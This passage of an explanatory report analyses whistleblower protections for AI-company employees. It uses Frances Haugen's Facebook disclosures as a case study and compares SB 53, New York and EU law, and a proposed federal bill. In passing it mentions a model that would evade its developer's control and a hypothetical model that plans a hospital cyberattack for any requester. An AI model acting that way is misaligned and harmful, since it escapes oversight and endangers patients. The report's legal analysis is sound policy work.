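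Statements made to the board itself were less useful to the shareholders. The judge dismissed a claim over one of them partly because the shareholders had not shown that Facebook meant it to influence investors. An AI company that misleads an outside safety evaluator might escape a securities claim for the same reason, unless it repeated the falsehood to investors or the public.

### When both numbers are true

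Facebook also said that, of the hate speech it removed, it found about 97 per cent before any user reported it. Haugen's lawyers responded by citing an internal estimate that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech.

These percentages measure different things. If users post 100,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 4,000, its software may have found 3,880 of those before users reported them. Facebook can then truthfully report 97 per cent while leaving 96 per cent of the hate speech online. An investor who heard only the 97 per cent figure could easily conclude that Facebook caught nearly everything. An AI developer could give a similar impression by reporting how quickly it stopped the misuse it detected without estimating how much it missed.

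The shareholders had a document that contradicted Facebook more directly, in which the share of hate speech that users had reported first was 98 per cent. Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected it because the shareholders could not say when it was written, who wrote it or what data it was based on. She also dismissed their claims about user numbers, the subject closest to ordinary financial fraud. According to an internal presentation, existing users had opened between 32 and 56 per cent of roughly 5,000 recent accounts, but the shareholders had not shown that the sample represented new accounts in general.

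### How the documents got out

Haugen secretly copied the documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. She told CBS she had to take enough that "no one can question that this is real" (Axios, *Facebook whistleblower's moment*, 2021). She gave the SEC thousands of pages, perhaps tens of thousands, according to Fortune (2021).

| Step | What happened | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Haugen took internal research and other documents | Uncertain, and weaker the more a person takes |
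| To the SEC | Her lawyers filed the complaints and supplied documents | Strong: a contract cannot block the report, and trade secret law gives immunity for disclosures made in confidence |
| To Congress | Her lawyers supplied redacted copies | Section 806 bans retaliation by a listed company, but she had already left |
| To the press | The Wall Street Journal used the documents from September 2021, and 17 US news organisations later reviewed the copies given to Congress | None under federal securities law |

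CBS News, one of the 17 organisations, had also obtained the complaints from a congressional source, so they became public even though the SEC has to protect a whistleblower's identity.

Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, told CBS News that the Dodd-Frank Act protected her from lawsuits. His claim was well founded for what she gave the SEC, but the Act did not stop Facebook from suing over what she gave to newspapers. Facebook had good reasons not to sue, since a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the documents and one of its executives had assured senators that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to Congress.

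Haugen's copying could also have caused her legal trouble. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against an employee who had copied about 11 gigabytes of her employer's files while preparing a fraud case. The court said that even if the law sometimes excused breaking a confidentiality agreement to expose fraud, it would not excuse copying so many files indiscriminately. Haugen wanted enough documents to make denial impossible, but copying more documents is harder to defend.

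### What the SEC did

The SEC told CBS News in 2021 that it "does not comment on the existence or nonexistence of a possible investigation". Later that year, Facebook told investors that it faced government inquiries about a former employee's allegations. No penalty, settlement or other public action by the SEC followed.

The SEC usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, so its time has run out for statements Facebook made before Haugen went public, unless Meta agreed to an extension. The agency has up to ten years to seek to recover profits from knowing fraud, so a case is still possible but looks unlikely.

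Nobody outside the SEC knows why it didn't act. The 2019 case was simpler because Facebook kept repeating one warning in its regular filings after one known event had made it misleading. Many of Haugen's complaints depended on testimony, interviews and percentages that Facebook could explain differently. SEC staff may have decided they could not prove the statements were false or important enough to investors. They may also have had other priorities.

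Because the SEC did not act, it also could not pay Haugen an award. The agency can pay a share of the money another authority collects only after bringing a successful case of its own, and even then state civil cases don't count. If the states' settlement had counted, the minimum award of 10 per cent would have been more than $1 billion.

### The shareholders' suit

The disclosures directly caused the shareholders' suit. The Ohio Attorney General filed the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2021) for a state pension fund less than six weeks after Haugen revealed her name. The complaint said that investors had "recently learned the truth" when she came forward.

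BLB&G's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation* says the judge denied Meta's attempt to dismiss the case "in substantial part". That description is generous to the shareholders, whom BLB&G represents, because only 14 of the 60 statements they challenged survived. Twelve of those concerned young Instagram users. In early 2026, the firm's page described the case as still in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

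The shareholders also had to show who had known the truth. Showing that all employees could read the research on teenagers wasn't enough, because an executive may never have opened it. The judge let the Instagram claims go ahead against Zuckerberg and two other executives because they had discussed the research in public. She dismissed the claim against Mosseri because she found insufficient evidence that he knew of the internal research when he spoke. An employee at an AI company therefore has much better evidence if they can show that a named executive received a worrying test result than if they can show only that the result was on the company's network.

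Courthouse News' *Meta must face claims that it misled the public* reports that the shareholders claim they lost more than $100 billion. The judge accepted for now that the disclosures had caused at least part of that loss, including a drop of $16.78 a share after Haugen appeared on television on October 3. The cause of that drop may be difficult to prove at trial, because Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours the next day.

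### What the states won

State officials were already worried about children on Instagram, and in May 2021, 44 attorneys general had asked Facebook to abandon a planned version for under-13s. But Ortutay and Chan (2026) say in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the investigation behind the later lawsuits followed newspaper reports, beginning with the Wall Street Journal's in 2021. Those reports relied on Haugen's documents. She had also contacted state officials, according to GBH's *Facebook's new whistleblower is renewing scrutiny of the social media giant* (2021).

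There is therefore strong evidence that her documents prompted the state cases, but much less that her complaints to the SEC did. The SEC could legally have shared what she sent with state attorneys general, but they could read much of it in the newspapers and ask her for the rest.

The states also contrasted Meta's public statements with what it knew privately, but they did not have to show that investors were deceived. In its lawsuit, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) accused Meta of "painstaking efforts to conceal unfavorable internal findings" about young people. The State of Tennessee argued that Meta had misled parents and other consumers and had limited access to alarming findings even among its own staff.

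A trial of some of these claims began in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if rival platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

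Some of the settlement's other terms may matter more than the money. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must limit how long teenagers use its platforms, and a court order forbids it from making misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general, so outsiders will have a regular way to check Meta's claims without waiting for another whistleblower like Haugen.

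Meta said giving teenagers a safe experience was "an absolute imperative" and that the settlement built on its longstanding efforts to support them. Between the 2021 newspaper reports and the settlement, it had added separate teen accounts with stronger protections. Some former employees and child safety experts call these accounts window dressing.

Lawsuits also revealed evidence that Haugen had not disclosed. Court filings by school districts described Project Mercury, an internal Meta study of people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to Newswav's *Meta accused of concealing research*. Meta ended the project, reportedly because it thought negative media coverage had influenced the participants, and later said that the method was flawed. People who know they have given up social media may well report feeling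 better because they expect to, but a study that changes people's behaviour is still better evidence of cause than a survey asking teenagers what they think Instagram does to them.

The claims by school districts and individual users are about harm caused by the product and might have gone ahead without Haugen. Meta settled the first school district case set for trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). It settled with another plaintiff in October, during jury selection in Los Angeles, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports.

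### New laws

Haugen testified to lawmakers in Washington, London and Brussels, but her influence on the laws that followed is easy to exaggerate. Before she testified, the European Commission had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, including a right for approved researchers to study data held by large platforms, and the British government had published a draft of what became the Online Safety Act in May 2021. Her evidence gave supporters of both laws new arguments.

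She had a clearer effect on the Kids Online Safety Act in the United States. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the hearing where she testified, introduced the bill four months later. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Later complaints by Meta insiders

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, filed a complaint with the SEC in April 2024. She alleged that the company had misled investors about its efforts to enter China, which included building a system that could censor users' posts. Meta replied that its past interest in China was no secret and that it had decided not to go ahead.

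In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration under the non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and criticising the company. Meta called the book false and defamatory, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. Her contract reportedly set damages of $50,000 for each breach, though Meta said later that year that she had not had to pay anything.

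The arbitrator's order did not stop the publisher from selling the book, and in April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee. Rule 21F-17 protected her right to report her allegations to the SEC, but not her right to repeat them on a book tour. An AI researcher bound by a similar clause could face a similar order for publicly describing a danger they had already reported to the SEC.

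In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers, also represented by Whistleblower Aid, accused the company of suppressing research on children's safety in virtual reality. They told Congress and federal regulators about an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. The researchers said a manager ordered them to delete the record of the interview. Meta said the group had stitched together a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022.

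The researchers also said that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers had advised staff on how to study sensitive subjects with less legal risk, for example by involving a lawyer so that communications might be privileged. If that is right, her disclosures left later whistleblowers with less to disclose. Involving a lawyer at every stage could make it harder to report to the SEC, because Rule 21F-17 has an exception for privileged communications, though a company can have good reasons to consult lawyers about research on children.

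### What carries over to AI developers

Facebook was a listed company and spoke to investors constantly. Anthropic and Alphabet are in the same position, so their employees can compare internal findings with public filings and earnings calls. An OpenAI employee may first have to find out what the company privately told a small group of investors.

AI developers also keep extensive records. Their test logs can be more precise than Instagram's surveys, and a log showing that nobody ran a promised test leaves little room for interpretation. Results showing that a model behaved dangerously in 3 of 200 trials are more open to interpretation, like the research on teenagers. The company can argue, perhaps correctly, that the test was artificial, the sample was small or the result was taken out of context.

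Many AI developers publish safety policies and detailed reports on new models, which gives employees specific statements to check. But a developer can revise a policy before breaking it, so an employee needs to keep a dated copy of the version investors saw.

Haugen's way of collecting evidence is a poor model for AI employees. She took a very large number of documents, many on subjects outside her own job. AI developers have stronger reasons to restrict access, and anyone who copied tens of thousands of their files would probably take valuable model designs too. The shareholders' quotations lacked details about who wrote each document, when, and which executives received it. Their case suggests that five documents with those details could be more useful to the SEC than thousands of pages without them.

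The states' success may be the hardest part to repeat with AI companies. The states could argue that Instagram had already harmed many of the millions of teenagers using it, but a dangerous ability that an AI developer discovers before release may not have hurt anyone yet. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach will test how far state law applies when the main complaint is about a risk to the public, although that breach had already happened.

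## What covers AI employees whose concern is not a securities violation?

A company can build a dangerous AI model without deceiving any investor. Suppose a tester at a private developer finds that the company's new model will plan how to hack a hospital's computer network for anyone who asks. The developer describes the danger accurately to its investors and decides to release the model anyway. The SEC has no case, and Section 21F doesn't protect the tester.

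Several other laws fill part of this gap. The last row of the table is a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who may report | About what | To whom | Can an NDA waive the right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues with power to investigate | No |
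| California's general law | Any employee | A breach of any law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | No |
| New York's general law | Employees and individual contractors, past and present | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Not expressly addressed |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and others with a work link | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer, an authority and sometimes the public | No |
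| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, past and present | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to deal with a serious danger | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | No |

The tester would probably be protected in New York but not in California, where most of the leading US developers have their headquarters.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and from what

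California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

The law gives its strongest right to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. As defined in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also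 do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The hospital example fails this test, no matter how many patients might die, because a human criminal would be directing the attack. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies this gap and a second one, which comes from the words "single incident". A model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate events at different times might not qualify either.

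It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that causes a loss of property, so a broad reading would cover anyone working on information security. A narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team. A court may eventually have to settle the question, but an engineer may have to decide whether to report a concern before then.

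### Reporting a breach of SB 53 itself

Every employee has a second route, because California already protected employees who report lawbreaking and SB 53 created new legal duties whose violation they can report. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

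SB 53 may cover cases that securities law misses. When Brackwater, the invented developer that skipped a biological weapons test, told only its customers that it tested every model, the SEC had no case because the claim had no link to a sale of securities. If Brackwater is a large developer, the same false claim could violate SB 53, and any of its employees could report it. A developer that skips a test its own framework requires may also violate the law, even if it says nothing false.

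### Internal channels and remedies

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reports every month on the investigation, and it must share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These rules could have helped the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, since their warning would have reached the board. But on a small team a manager may easily guess who wrote an anonymous report, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the writer.

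The text published by FindLaw forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so the clause itself is unlawful, as it is under Rule 21F-17. An employee who sues over retaliation benefits from the same burden of proof as under section 806. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

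A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat to a company than a fine. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for a breach of the whistleblower rules, which is 0.002 per cent of $500 million in revenue.

The biggest weakness may be that a covered employee can be fully protected for giving a warning to someone who has no power to act on it. The SEC can fine a company that lied to investors, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such dangers either.

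Section 1102.7 of the state's Labor Code requires officials to keep the identity of a caller to the attorney general's hotline confidential during the initial review. The institute also criticises the outside channels for having no confidentiality requirement, but that is too harsh on the hotline.

### The September 2025 amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, limited the new right to covered employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft and called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group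 Oakland Privacy said that an employee would now need a "crystal ball" to know whether a danger was big enough.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. He defended the law as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports and covered contractors too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the sponsors wanted to protect the public but took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets and of employees using the protections unfairly.

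Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit who can receive a report, but not who can make one, because a contractor who goes to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee who does the same. The fear of unfair use is harder to dismiss, since giving more people rights would probably lead to more disputes.

The Public Press also lists warnings given before any harm occurs as unprotected, which appears to be wrong. Covered employees can report a danger from a foreseeable risk, so Wiener was right to tell the newspaper that protection applies "before or after" the harm. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but that term only helps define which employees are covered.

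Other critics gave California's SB 53 some credit. Sophie Luskin welcomed its internal reporting channels and workplace notices in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025). In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argued that much depends on how the state interprets the law.

### California's general law and its limits on silence

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can rebut it. The section doesn't cover contractors, which is a serious omission because AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no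 law.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from using a contract to prevent reports that section 1102.5 protects. Another California law, in force since 2022, bars employers of every kind from using a departure agreement to stop a person from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. It also requires them to give the person at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The seven-day deadline in OpenAI's 2024 departure papers was about the shortest that this law allows.

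Unlike Rule 21F-17, the 2022 law isn't limited to disclosures to a government agency, so it could help someone speak to a journalist. But it was written mainly to cover harassment and discrimination. It doesn't protect someone who wants to publicise a danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear whether a breach of an AI safety law counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace".

### New York and the European Union

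New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it as one of the few frontier AI frameworks without whistleblower protections. New York relies instead on section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers every industry. Employees can report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if it breaks no law. They don't have to show that it threatens 50 people, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough.

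Section 740 would therefore probably protect the hospital tester if they told a state agency. The tester would normally have to try to tell a supervisor first, except in cases such as imminent danger. The main limitation is geographical, since a tester in San Francisco can't normally use New York's employment law just because the company has an office in Manhattan.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including volunteers, shareholders and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for reporting them in November 2025.

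A report must concern a breach of EU law, but under the AI Act, failing to address some dangers can be a breach. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include help with cyberattacks. If the developer in the hospital example sells its model in Europe and has done nothing about the danger, a tester in Paris might have a protected report. The report probably wouldn't be protected if the developer had taken reasonable precautions and some danger remained.

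The directive also protects people who disclose information publicly, including to the press, if they reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. No contract can waive these rights. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so a tester employed in California who reports to the AI Office could still have difficulty getting a European court to reverse their dismissal.

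### The federal bill, clause by clause

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with support from both parties. The House version is H.R. 3460. The legislation would protect AI workers in every state, whether or not their company is publicly traded.

**What they can report.** The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines an "AI violation" as either any breach of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The hospital tester could rely on the second definition, because releasing the model without fixing the problem looks like such a failure.

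The bill also covers an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI. An engineer could report that model weights sit on a badly protected server, even if nobody has taken them and no law requires better protection. This provision applies only to systems at or beyond the state of the art.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. The original text already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say that a later version, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill, added them.

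The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a congressional committee. It would also cover reports to a supervisor, or to someone else at the company with power to investigate or act. It would not cover reports to journalists or outside safety groups, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could not have relied on it for anything they told METR or Redwood Research. It might have protected their warnings to managers.

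A worker who wins would get their job back, double the lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. As under section 806, the worker would have to complain to the Department of Labor before going to federal court.

The bill sets the same long time limits for a court case as Section 21F does. But the complaint to the Department of Labor follows the procedures of an aviation safety law, which give a worker only 90 days to file. The bill doesn't clearly replace that deadline, so a worker who missed it might never reach court. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that sets the deadline for these complaints.

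No agreement could waive the rights or remedies the bill provides, or force a worker into arbitration before seeking relief. The arbitration rule would improve on Section 21F for workers at private AI companies, whose employers can send Section 21F retaliation claims to arbitration.

The bill offers no awards, so a worker who reported under it and was not punished for reporting would receive no money, even though an SEC whistleblower in the same position can earn millions of dollars. The SEC's model would be hard to copy here because its awards are a percentage of the money collected from lawbreakers, and a company that creates a danger without breaking the law pays no fine.

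### Where the bill stands, and who wants it changed

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025). More than a year later, no further action had been recorded. The bill has not become law and, like the SEC Whistleblower Reform Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The June 2026 amendment to the defence bill offered a better chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

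Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill, but in July they proposed many changes to it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They want to delete the words about failing "to appropriately respond", which they say would make a worker prove both the danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and would let a company use any response, however superficial, as a defence. They have a point about the defence, but they overstate the burden of proof. The bill protects a report about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so the worker would not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate.

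Gitau and colleagues' more important proposal is to add a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, on contract clauses that scare people out of reporting. The bill stops a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected report, but it doesn't stop the company from writing such a clause.

They would also count equity in the double back pay. Anthropic's engineers have a median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, according to self-reported figures they cite. An engineer on that pay who spent six months out of work would recover about $280,000 if only salary counted, and about $557,000 if equity did too.

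Other proposals would:

- protect outside evaluators who have a written agreement giving them access to a model
- cover breaches of state AI laws, such as SB 53
- treat the withdrawal of a worker's visa sponsorship as a form of retaliation
- protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious
- fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation.

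The proposal on evaluators is becoming more urgent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Once they do, more people will see evidence of danger while working for someone other than the developer. The revenue fine looks excessive as drafted, since a company with $30 billion in revenue could owe $300 million for mistreating one contractor, though $10,000 is clearly too little.

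### What employers object to

In the debate over SB 53, AI companies mainly objected that it could lead to bad publicity, the loss of trade secrets and many claims from people with a grievance. These concerns are stronger for the federal bill because it covers contractors and has no 50-person threshold.

A company could also argue that safety staff disagree about almost every release. If everyone who loses the argument can call the outcome a failure to respond to a danger, the company may find it risky to dismiss any of them, even for poor work. Sayidali and colleagues answer that "substantial and specific danger" has been the standard for federal employees for decades, so courts know how to apply it. That history helps clarify the phrase, but judges have had little practice applying it to forecasts about a new technology.

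The trade secret objection is weaker because the bill protects reports to officials and managers, not to competitors or the press. Members of Congress are the least secure of these recipients, but a narrower bill could require workers to send model designs only to an agency or committee equipped to protect them.

### The frontier AI bills of 2026

A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broad AI bill considered in June 2026, included a subtitle on whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by some of the same lawmakers, dropped those protections, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The post describes them as the best part of the earlier draft and their omission as odd, because the new bill created a confidential channel for reporting incidents. Employees could have used that channel,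 but the bill would have given them no new protection against being fired for doing so.

By early December Congress had three major proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare all three without mentioning whistleblowers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency as the main elements of SAFE AI, but not employee protections. Summaries often leave out smaller clauses, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the bills lack whistleblower protections, but they do suggest that whistleblowers are not a priority for the sponsors.

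SAFE AI could still help employees indirectly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The hospital tester could explain the danger to an evaluator who understood the test and could recommend blocking the release. But most of SAFE AI's measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and New York's section 740 would continue to apply.

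### What company policies add

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its departure agreements, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The policy describes internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and confirms that staff can report to government agencies. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised that any non-disparagement clause would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed.

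Alphabet's public code of conduct covers staff at its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and Meta has a similar code. Both companies offer a way to report misconduct and forbid retaliation for using it. These codes deal mainly with breaches of law or company rules, so they give less guidance to someone who thinks a permitted release is dangerous. A company with such a code may still enforce a non-disparagement clause, as Meta has sought to do against Sarah Wynn-Williams. xAI wrote in its August 2025 risk framework that employees have whistleblower protections when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. That is narrower than Anthropic's promise, which covered public criticism.

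A company's own policy can go further than any of the American laws. The company can protect contractors and evaluators, accept concerns about any danger, and name a board member with technical expertise to receive them. It can also let staff discuss specified information with a named outside group, which might have prevented the dispute over what OpenAI's researchers could tell METR.

A company can usually rewrite its own whistleblower policy, and it investigates complaints against itself. The policy can't force a regulator to act or guarantee that a judge will reinstate a dismissed employee. An employee might persuade a court that the policy was part of the employment contract, though companies often draft policies to avoid this. A promise of protection is more secure in a signed agreement that the company can't change alone.

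AI employees who are unsure whether a concern is serious can use Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded. It lets them anonymously put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This could help them decide whether to report, but more precise questions are harder to ask without revealing a secret.

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026 and gave a warning outside any reporting scheme. None of the American whistleblower laws in the table protects statements to the general public. Someone who has left no longer faces dismissal, and what they can safely say depends mostly on the contracts they signed. Under a clause like the one Anthropic promised in 2024, they could criticize the company but, as at OpenAI, could not disclose confidential test results.
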